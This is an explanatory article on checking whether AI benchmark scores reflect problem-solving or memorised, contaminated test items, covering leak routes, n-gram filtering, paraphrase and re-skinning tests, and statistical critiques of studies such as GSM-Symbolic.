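# Checking whether an AI benchmark measures solving or recall: rephrasing, re-skinning, planted answers and contamination

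## What a benchmark score can hide

An AI benchmark is a standardized test for AI models, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the responses. Developers and researchers use the scores to judge which model is stronger and which training method works better. Scores have also influenced AI funding and research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods in 1987 on a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which contributed to a loss of AI funding. It also describes how a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 started the deep learning boom.

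A benchmark item is a question or task together with its reference answer or grading test. The reference answer is called the gold answer. Programming benchmarks often store a gold patch instead, which is a known correct change to the code, and grade a model by running tests on the code it writes. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and metric used to measure it. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. A score of 90% means that the model matched the reference answer on 90% of the problems, but people quote it as a measure of mathematical reasoning. The extent to which a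 score supports that reading is called construct validity, a term borrowed from psychological testing.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on smaller collections of questions, solutions and exercises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Many benchmarks are also on the internet, so a model's training data can include test items, their answers or close equivalents, which is called contamination.

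*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. A model can also earn marks without solving the questions, and it has more ways to do so than the student who saw the key.

A high score can hide memorisation, where the model repeats an answer it saw in training instead of deriving it. It can also hide the use of surface cues, which are features that go with the right answer but aren't part of the problem. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the longest option may usually be correct. Medical images have such cues too. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of three public collections of brain-tumour scans, recommends a baseline that reads only the file headers, the technical data stored with each image, as the easiest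 check. If this baseline beats guessing without seeing the images, something about where the files came from predicts the diagnosis, and an image model may be relying on the same thing.

The last way is to find the answer during the test, which is called test-time contamination. A model that can run commands may find the fix for a programming task in the version history of the code it has to repair, and a model that can search the web may find the benchmark with its labels. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this, and neither does using a benchmark published after the model finished training.

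### How items reach the training data

The most direct way for a model to end up recalling answers is to train on the benchmark file itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have been pretrained but have not had most of their post-training. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and had to keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next problems of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, in their original order, with the reference solutions and the original's misspelling "examble". Across the whole test, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval items and 80.1% of GSM8K items in full. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%. It is hard to see how a model could write questions that weren't in its prompt, in file order and with the same typos, unless some copy of the file had been in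 its training data.

Test questions can enter training data by accident. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists public datasets that include evaluation splits as one way this happens. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in a post-training dataset of the open model Olmo 3. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error. Developers also include test data deliberately to rank higher on leaderboards, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026).

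Discussion of a benchmark spreads its items further. People write blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions, and others copy the questions into forums and derivative datasets. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that this soon makes a new benchmark difficult to keep out of anyone's training data. Even if a developer blocks the original file, the data can still include a blog post that works through one of the questions.

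Benchmark items are often older than the benchmark. Makers of code benchmarks typically collect their material from GitHub, LeetCode and StackOverflow (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*). Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused data from an existing benchmark and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material. Keeping the items private does not prevent a model from having seen their sources. Angulo and colleagues describe a private benchmark in clinical genomics whose makers wrote the items from published case reports. No item leaked, but the model was trained on the reports. A similar problem arises when a model must predict which gene will turn out to cause a disease, but its training data extends past the date of the discovery.

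Text written by models is a newer route for benchmark problems to enter training data. Developers build synthetic training data from benchmark problems, and they also train models on the outputs of other models (distillation). Through distillation, even a benchmark with restricted access can end up in a training corpus.

Any of these texts may contain a benchmark item that has been reworded, reformatted or translated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the company filtered its training data but still found rephrased questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, along with official solutions and model-written answers. Anthropic had searched the data because the model sometimes stated a correct answer that its reasoning had not led to.

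Training data can contain texts that match a benchmark item in meaning but share little of its wording, which Spiesberger and colleagues call soft contamination. In Olmo 3's training data, they found at least one such match for 75.9% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every item in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. Training on such texts can raise scores too.

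### Filtering by shared runs of words

Developers' standard defence against contamination is to look for stretches of text that a training document shares with a benchmark. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so a text of 100 tokens contains 81 runs of 20 (tokens 1 to 20, then 2 to 21, and so on). The filter lists the n-grams in the benchmark and in each training document, then deletes documents that share too many with the benchmark. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on a translated training corpus, credits OpenAI's GPT-3 with making this normal practice.

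Anthropic published the document-filtering settings it used for Claude Opus 4.5. For multiple-choice tests, it removed any document that contained five or more exact matches of a question with its answer. For longer items, it removed documents whose 20-token runs had more than a 40% overlap with any evaluation. It also removed documents containing canary strings, unique markers that some benchmark makers put in their files so that they can be filtered out.

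The 40% rule can miss benchmark items even when they are copied verbatim. Anthropic does not specify whether the 40% is a share of the document's runs or the evaluation's. If it is the document's, a long forum thread that quotes one question falls well below the threshold. If it is the evaluation's, so does a page that contains only a handful of several hundred items.

Rewording defeats the filter with much less effort. Changing one token breaks every 20-token run that contains it, up to 20 of them. If a 100-token item is copied onto a page by itself, changing tokens 20, 40 and 60 breaks 60 of its 81 runs and lowers the overlap to 26%. Changing tokens 80 and 100 as well leaves no shared runs, although 95 of the 100 tokens are the same and the problem has not changed. A translation shares no runs with the original.

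Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several published filters and tested them on the matching pairs they had found in Olmo 3's data. Anthropic's pipeline removed 0.78% of the pairs for CodeForces and 0.04% for MBPP. The best single method removed 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.87% and 0.57%. These figures probably make filters look somewhat worse than they are, since the Olmo team had already decontaminated its data, which would have removed the easy matches. The definition of a match is also broad, since it includes training texts that pose a more general problem than the test item. Even so, a filter that looks for identical strings cannot catch the rest. The K2-Horizon team used much shorter runs, of 8, and gave rare runs more weight than common ones, but still concedes in its report that a paraphrased or translated item "will not be found".

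### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a model can solve 60 of a benchmark's 100 items, but a random 30 of the items leaked into its training data and it memorised them all. It could have solved 60% of those 30 anyway, which is 18, so the leak adds the other 12 and the model scores 72. Its clean accuracy, the score it would have had without any exposure, is 60, and the remaining 12 points are inflation.

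In general, if c is the clean accuracy and L is the share of items the model memorised, the score is c + (1 − c) × L. Solving for c gives (score − L) / (1 − L), which here is (0.72 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 60%. The same leak raises a weaker model's score more. A model that can solve only 20 items would score 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 44, a gain of 24 points, so the leak narrows the gap between the two models from 40 points to 28.

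The formula assumes that the leaked items are a random sample. The leak adds nothing if the model could already solve all 30 of them, and it raises the score to 90 if the model could solve none. Real leaks are not random. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have a match in the training data, which would make the inflation smaller than the formula gives.

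*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* corrects a score by marking every leaked item wrong, and calls the result an Anti-Hack score. In the example it would be 42, which is only a lower bound because it also counts as wrong the 18 leaked items that the model could have solved. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base falls from 100 to 3.66 on HumanEval, but with 96.3% of the items leaked it could not have scored more than 3.7 however well it programs. Scoring only the items that did not leak would be fairer (42 of 70 in the example, again 60%), provided that enough of them remain and that they are no harder than the others.

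### Checking from the outside

These calculations require knowing which items leaked, and outsiders cannot search the training data of a closed model. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to test their items for contamination, hold some items back, and find out whether their source material is in common training corpora. Few seem to do any of this. Cao and colleagues surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that 79.8% did not consider or handle contamination. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a review of medical benchmarks, found the same of 49 out of 56. Those who report scores also rarely address the problem. Angulo and colleagues audited 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and found that 21% at least touched on whether test items had been in the training data and 5% addressed it fully. The two coders in that audit often disagreed, so its percentages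 are rough.

That leaves the model's behaviour as evidence. The procedures vary, but each check makes a change whose effect on a solver is known in advance, then tests whether the model behaves like a solver. Someone who can solve a problem can still solve it when it is reworded. If a number is changed so that the answer changes, a solver gives the new answer, whereas a model that is reciting may give the old one. On 100 fresh items of equal difficulty, the score of the model in the example should fall from 72 to about 60.

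A check can raise a false alarm when there is no contamination, or it can miss real contamination. If a rewording also makes the questions harder to read, it will lower the score even of a model that solves them without recall, causing a false alarm. If a model still recalls the answers after the rewording, the check will miss the contamination. Chance can also cause a miss, because with 100 old items and 100 fresh ones the standard error of the difference is nearly 7 points, so a real inflation of 12 points could be mistaken for chance. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding on the changes before scoring and reporting both scores with their intervals. They treat a gap larger than expected by chance as evidence of contamination, but not proof.

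Changing a leak check to reduce false alarms usually makes it miss more leaks, and vice versa. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts an item as leaked only if the model writes out the question, any options or context, and the reference answer in full, ignoring only case and spacing. That rule misses every paraphrase. It can also raise false alarms on WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, because a model that has just read one sentence can easily write the other. All four base models matched on between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande items.

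Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often their detector, a language model that judged whether a training text matched a test item, missed matches or raised false alarms. Against 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand, it recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent ones. Where one task contained the other, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that did not match. Because of the misses, they conclude that their counts of contaminated items are lower bounds, but false alarms inflate those counts. They checked up to 100 candidate texts per item in each training dataset. At a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, 100 unrelated texts would produce at least one false match for more than 99% of items. To reduce such errors, they had a stronger model re-examine the flagged pairs.

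## Rephrasing a question so that the answer should stay the same

Paraphrase invariance means a model gives the same answer when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model answers the published wording correctly but fails on a faithful rewording, it may have memorised the answer to the published text.

The idea comes from software testing. Even when a program's correct output is hard to work out, a tester may know how a change in the input should affect it. A route planner, for example, should give the same distance whether the user types "Street" or "St". Software engineers call such checks metamorphic tests. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues brought invariance tests to language software with CheckList, a testing method. Changing the city in a customer's message, for instance, should not change whether a program classifies the message as a complaint. *MAWILE*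 (2026), a paper on testing AI models that grade other models' work, builds on the same approach.

### Running the test

The tester writes paraphrases, checks them, gives the model the original and paraphrased questions under the same settings, and compares the results question by question. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, ran a simple version on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The sample had 300 questions from the easier part (ARC-Easy) and 299 from the harder part (ARC-Challenge). Two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, took turns rewriting the questions for the other to answer, so that neither answered questions written in its own style.

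The rewriting model had instructions to keep every number, unit and name. It rewrote only the question, not the answer options, so the correct letter stayed the same. A program rejected any rewrite that was empty, identical to the original or less than 60% of its length, and requested another up to three times. If every attempt failed, the original question went into the paraphrased set, which brings the measured difference closer to zero. None of these checks tested whether the meaning had stayed the same, and Navarro Carranza checked rewrites by hand and found that some had added or lost information.

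The answering model ran at temperature zero, so it always chose the most probable next token. With random sampling, an answer can change between two runs of the same question, and the tester could mistake the change for an effect of the wording. The output format and the program that read the answers were also the same for both versions.

The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the paraphrases. Qwen's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on ARC-Easy and from 89% to 83% on ARC-Challenge. Mistral's fell from 84% to 74% on ARC-Easy and from 75% to 69% on ARC-Challenge.

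### Counting the answers that change

The accuracy gap between the original and rephrased questions does not measure how many answers changed. Suppose three models each answer 500 questions in both wordings, and each gets 360 right in the original wording.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both wordings | 338 | 280 | 290 |
| Right only in the original | 22 | 80 | 70 |
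| Right only in the paraphrase | 2 | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong in both wordings | 138 | 80 | 70 |
| Accuracy gap | 4 points | 4 points | 0 points |
| Consistency rate | 95.2% | 72% | 72% |
| McNemar statistic | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0 |

Model C has no accuracy gap, although 140 of its results changed. The consistency rate reflects these changes. In the table, it is the share of items the model gets right both times or wrong both times. A stricter version requires the same answer both times, so a switch from one wrong option to another also counts as a change.

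Models A and B have the same gap, but nearly all of A's changes are losses, while B's go in both directions. McNemar's test captures this difference. It ignores items whose result stayed the same and checks whether the changes lean one way more than coin tosses would. The statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of items right only in the original and c is the number right only in the paraphrase. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Model A is far above that and Model B is below it.

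A test that treated the two accuracies as separate samples of 500 questions would not detect even Model A's loss. The standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance. Pairing removes the variation due to differences in question difficulty, because every question appears in both versions.

Qwen's 6-point gap on ARC-Easy amounts to about 18 of the 300 questions. It would be significant by McNemar's test if no more than 84 results had changed. Navarro Carranza reports that most changes were losses, but gives neither the counts nor a significance test.

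### Scores and rankings after rewording

Several larger studies have since covered dozens of models. Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, introduced the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector, which rewords a benchmark's questions and applies McNemar's test to each model's answers before and after. It labels a model as overfitted if significantly more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They ran it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. The detector flagged 22 of 27 open models and all five OpenAI models when Claude 3.5 Haiku did the rewording, and 20 of the 27 open models when DeepSeek 3 did.

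The losses were small: the open models lost on average 2.15% of their correct answers with Claude's rewording and 1.87% with DeepSeek's, and GPT-5-mini fell from 90.56% to 88.35%. With this many questions, McNemar's test can detect a fall of a point or two, so the number of flagged models is a poor measure of how much their scores depend on wording.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on five paraphrases of every question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, the models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, 28 of the models scored lower on paraphrases than on the originals, five scored about the same and one scored higher.

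Rewording the questions hardly changed the order of the models. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models before and after rewording. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at most 28 of the 561 pairs among the 34 models swapped places on any one benchmark.

They also found that a very poor model can have a high consistency rate. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together. Four of the weakest models have the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. This would happen if all four always chose the same option, which would also make them perfectly consistent however the questions were worded.

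The kind of rewording matters too. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on questions reworded either by replacing words with synonyms or by changing only the grammar, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, the synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average and the grammatical changes by 1.6. The ranking of models on MMLU barely changed, with τ at 0.98 and 0.99. It was less stable on SQuAD, where models find answers in Wikipedia passages, and on AMEGA, a test of clinical judgement. The grammatical changes lowered τ to 0.87 on both, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th place on SQuAD.

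In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. τ can still be high when this happens. Their main comparison has eight models, which form 28 pairs, so swapping two neighbours changes the ranking but leaves τ at 0.93. Rewording can therefore decide which of two closely matched models comes first, but it seldom puts a weak model above a strong one.

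The effect of paraphrasing also differs greatly between strong models. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points and GPT-5's by 5.66. However, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to changes in wording.

The drop is much larger when a model gets credit for a problem only if it answers every wording correctly. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on about 20 variants of each problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, but it answered every version correctly for only 38.2% of them. It answered at least one version correctly for 99.2%. The drop to 38.2% is not comparable with an ordinary accuracy gap, because small losses accumulate across wordings. If each of 20 rewordings independently caused a model to miss 5% of the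 problems it had answered correctly, it would answer only 36% of those problems correctly in all 20 rewordings.

A study that tests only one paraphrase per question misses most of the instability. Across the full set of variants, answers to 67.2% of problems switched between right and wrong at least once. Testing one randomly chosen variant revealed only 30% of those problems, while testing ten revealed 93%.

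The figures reported by Thakur and colleagues and by Cohen-Inger and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that better models depend more on the published wording. A model that gets 95% of the original questions right can gain on at most 5% of them but lose on 95%, while a weak model has few correct answers to lose. Even if rewording disturbed all models equally, the strong ones would show larger net losses.

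### Option order, formatting and language

Testers can also keep the question the same and shuffle the answer options. A model that has memorised "C" as the answer may still choose C after the correct option has moved to A. The tester counts how often the model picks the old position. A model guessing at random among four options would pick it about 25% of the time.

Formatting tests use changes that a person would barely notice. Romanou and colleagues added typos, split and merged words, and put stray spaces, quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt. The worst of the word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.49 points and GPT-5's by 9.32. The stray characters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points but Opus's by only 1.9. Typos probably did not lower Opus's score by disrupting its recall of the published text, because a paraphrase changes more of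 that text and barely affected the score.

Translation could serve as an especially thorough paraphrase because it changes every word and keeps the question, but a model can carry what it learned from a leaked item across languages. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small open models on English material together with 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test questions in Arabic, then tested them in English. All four scored higher as the share of Arabic questions increased. From 0% to 100%, Mistral's score rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama's from 33.2% to 43.1%, Gemma's from 22.0% to 28.4% and Qwen's from 55.3% to 58.1%. The models given more Arabic questions also received more training overall, which may explain part of the gain. Two existing contamination tests that work on the English text mostly failed to detect the exposure.

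Abbas and colleagues then asked each question in English, Arabic and French, and recorded how often a model gave the same answer in all three. Three random guesses among four options would agree 6.25% of the time. After full exposure, agreement rose from 27% to 85% for Gemma, but only from 24% to 31% for Mistral, whose score had improved the most.

This measure is hard to interpret. Agreement between versions is the warning sign here, whereas with paraphrases it is disagreement, but a model that can solve the questions will also give the same answers across languages. Gemma's English accuracy was only 28% after full exposure, so most of its agreement was probably on wrong answers, perhaps because it had come to favour one letter. Abbas and colleagues accept that high agreement can have causes other than contamination, and present the measure as a diagnostic, not as proof of exposure. They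 could compare each model with an unexposed copy, which an outsider testing a commercial model does not have.

### Errors in scoring and in the paraphrases

Some of the sensitivity in these studies may come from the way they score answers. If a scoring program looks for the letter C, it will mark a model wrong for writing out the correct option in words. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such errors account for much of the sensitivity that earlier work reported. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 instruction templates that varied the request and the option labels but not the wording of the questions.

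A common shortcut for scoring ARC-Challenge compares the probabilities a model gives to the options instead of reading a written answer. With this shortcut, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether the written answers matched the gold answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the scoring program could already recognise equivalent formulas, and the rankings were stable without a judge.

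So better scoring removes most of the swings in averages and rankings, but not the changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. As with Model C in the table, the average can stay steady while many individual results change.

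Rigid scoring also doesn't easily explain the losses in the Chameleon study. The instructions, options and scoring were the same for both versions, so a model that answered in an unreadable format would usually lose marks on both. Rigid scoring may well have lowered some scores, though. On GPQA, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 16.85% on the original questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

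Faulty paraphrases are a more serious problem for the studies that reword the questions themselves. Kostić and colleagues and Cohen-Inger and colleagues both tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on MMLU. Synonyms lowered the models' scores by 9.3 and 10.2 points in the first study, while rewording lowered them by 2.2 and 2.3 in the second. The studies also differed in their test settings and in the scores on the original questions, but the paraphrases are the most likely cause of the gap. Cohen-Inger and colleagues kept technical terms and left the options unchanged. Kostić and colleagues told their rewriting model to preserve domain terms, but had it rewrite the options too. In one psychology question, the correct option, Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory well hesitate.

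The more careful study also has faults. Cohen-Inger and colleagues print, as a sign of overfitting, a maths question in which 7 divided by the reciprocal of an integer became 7 divided by the integer, which is a different equation. An example from Thakur and colleagues also looks doubtful. The original problem states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another, but the rewrite replaces this with a question about how much thinner it is. Phi-4's answer was that there was not enough information. The printed rewrite is abridged, but if the full version also left out the measurement, that answer was correct.

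Even a few errors in the rewrites can matter when the gap in scores is small. Cohen-Inger and colleagues had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 compare every rewrite with its original, and it found errors in 1% to 2% of them, enough to have produced much of a two-point fall if left uncorrected. They corrected these errors and checked about 20% of the MMLU rewrites by hand.

A rephrased question should keep the original's technical terms and answer options. A checker should then judge whether someone who sees only the new version would reach the same answer. Thakur and colleagues gave this task to a language model but did not compare its verdicts with human ones. When they changed the models that did the rewriting, checking and marking, the average share of problems on which a tested model went from a right answer to a wrong one fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The ranking of the tested models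 by fragility hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the size of the losses. Romanou and colleagues added human annotators for the edits most likely to damage meaning, and the annotators found that 99.8% of the cases they judged had kept all the crucial information.

Even edits unrelated to the question can change a model's results. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, applied 20 kinds of edit to benchmarks and measured the consistency rate for ten models. Putting irrelevant text such as a web link before MMLU questions changed 5.2% of the results from right to wrong or the reverse, while replacing words with synonyms changed 6.5%. Most of the apparent sensitivity to synonyms may therefore be a general instability that almost any edit would expose. The direction of the changes still matters, because such instability should produce gains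 as well as losses.

### Why a drop does not prove contamination

A significant drop in accuracy on good paraphrases is evidence that the model's success depends partly on the wording. Contamination is one possible cause, but the model may also handle common phrasings better than rare ones, or it may have learned the style of exam questions without having seen these particular items.

Sun and colleagues used ten models in which three contamination detectors had found no contamination on any benchmark, yet editing the questions still changed the models' results. On MMLU, shuffling the options altered 18.6% of the results, translation into French 19.9%, and a heavy combination of edits 31.4%. Some of the heavier edits were faulty. One turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the stored answer wrong. The detectors may also have missed some exposure,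 but undetected contamination seems unlikely to explain changes this large in all ten models.

If contamination were the main cause of the drops, older and better-known benchmarks should show larger ones. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost marks on the older of their six benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not significant. The Chameleon results show the opposite pattern. Cohen-Inger and colleagues regard GPQA as too new to have influenced training much, yet five of the six models they tested on it lost between 4% and 15% of their correct answers at the mildest setting, compared with an average of about 2% on MMLU. The GPQA evidence is limited, because it comes from six models with low scores on 546 questions, and a different model did the rewording. Still, a test that detects contamination should not produce larger drops on the less exposed benchmark.

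A tester could also give the same paraphrases to models of similar ability that are known not to have trained on the benchmark. If those models lose 2 points and the suspected model loses 10, the paraphrases probably don't explain the larger drop, and contamination becomes a more likely explanation.

Recall can survive rewording, so a model whose score does not drop may still be relying on it. The translated questions in the Arabic study raised English scores, and *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) had already found that a 13-billion-parameter model could reach very high scores by training on reworded test items.

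## Re-skinning a problem while keeping its structure

Re-skinning replaces a problem's names, numbers, setting or notation but keeps the reasoning needed to solve it. Rewording a maths problem leaves its numbers unchanged, which may be enough for a model to recall the answer.

### Turning a problem into a template

In one GSM8K problem, a woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew to play with. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

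Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned this problem and 99 others from GSM8K into templates. The first step is to replace everything that can change with a variable. Slightly shortened, the toy problem becomes:

> {name} gets out toys for her {relative}. There are {x} building blocks, {y} stuffed animals and {z} stacking rings. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to {total}. How many balls were in the tube?

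Whoever writes the template then gives each variable a list or range of values and adds conditions that keep the problem sensible. Here x, y and z run from 5 to 100, the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. The four groups of toys must add up to the total. In a problem where children share sweets equally, the number of sweets must instead be divisible by the number of children.

A program draws values at random, computes the gold answer as total − (x + y + z), and checks the conditions. If it draws 40, 25 and 15 with a total of 200, the answer is 120 and the program keeps the question. If it draws 60, 70 and 50 with the same total, the answer is 20, below the permitted minimum, so it discards the question and draws again. These ranges give about 100 million combinations of numbers, not counting changes of names.

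Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 instances from each template, 5,000 questions in all. They read ten random instances of each template and, after testing the models, also read any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks can catch broken questions, but not questions that are merely harder than the originals.

### Names, numbers and settings

The shallowest re-skin changes only the objects and people in the problem. If the blocks become marbles and the nephew becomes a cousin, the numbers and the answer (14) stay the same, so a model that recognises the problem from its numbers can still recall the answer.

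Changing the numbers usually changes the answer, so a model can't rely on a memorised answer, but it can still use a memorised method. A model that has learned to add three quantities and subtract the sum from a total can solve all 100 million versions of the toy problem. Whether that counts as recall depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Applying a learned method is a good way to do school arithmetic, but it doesn't show that a model can find a method for itself.

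A new setting or notation changes a problem's appearance the most. The toy problem could become one about a theatre that sells 62 tickets to four groups of people, or a puzzle in which invented symbols stand for the digits. The formal problem is the same, but the solver has to find its structure again in unfamiliar wording. A tester can change programming tasks in the same way by rewriting the story, renaming the functions, and running the reference solution on new inputs to get the expected outputs.

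### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o scored 95% on the 100 original questions and 94.9% on the re-skinned ones. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%, and its older Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%. Changing only the names left scores near their original level, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Scores also varied between sets of 100 re-skinned questions, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets differed by around 15 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data, and suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops.

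Much of this variation is within the range of chance. The ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) pointed this out. If a model has an 82.1% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.821 × 0.179 / 100), or 3.8 percentage points. Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The best and worst of 50 random sets would typically be about 17 points apart, so chance can explain a gap of 15.

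The original score is uncertain too, because it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% has a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 93%, which includes the 82.1% it scored after re-skinning. Ivanova and colleagues compared the two scores for all 25 models and found a significant difference for only four. Three of those models scored lower after re-skinning, and one, Llama3-8b, scored higher.

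Two of those four results are doubtful. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same published re-skinned score, 25.6%, although their original scores were 50% and 33%. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version also share a score, 74.6%. Someone probably copied one row into the other.

The two sides also used statistical tests that err in opposite directions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact and tested whether the 50 re-skinned scores differed from it, which made almost every drop significant. Ivanova and colleagues treated the original and re-skinned questions as unrelated samples instead of pairing them, which can hide real drops. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they object to those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem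 should not start getting it wrong when only the names change.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and used a test that takes the pairing into account. For each model they fitted the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + u

where p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a re-skinned one, and u measures how easy that template is for the model. A negative b means that the model does worse on new versions of the same problems. To find out whether b could be due to chance, they refitted the equation 2,000 times on random resamples of the templates.

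Eight of the 20 models had a significant effect. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests at the 5% level, so the drop is real for some models, though far from all. Gemma-7b was not among the eight, and Llama3-8b, whose score had apparently risen, now showed the effect. This suggests that the duplicated rows were wrong.

### Harder arithmetic

A real drop can still come from harder questions. In the toy problem, the original total of 62 and answer of 14 both lie outside the template's ranges, so the template can produce only versions with larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues found the same shift across the benchmark. They measured the size of a question's numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms, a sum that rises by one when a number becomes ten times as large. The original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, scores 5.1, and the version with 40, 25, 15 and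 200 scores 6.5.

Ivanova and colleagues gave two models plain additions to estimate how much the larger numbers reduce accuracy. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three steps of the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8b, the difference was only 0.8 points. Arithmetic could therefore explain such a drop, but this is too little evidence to conclude that it does, because the estimate covers a single template, chosen because the paper printed it.

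Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that arithmetic errors were rare. They checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two percentage points.

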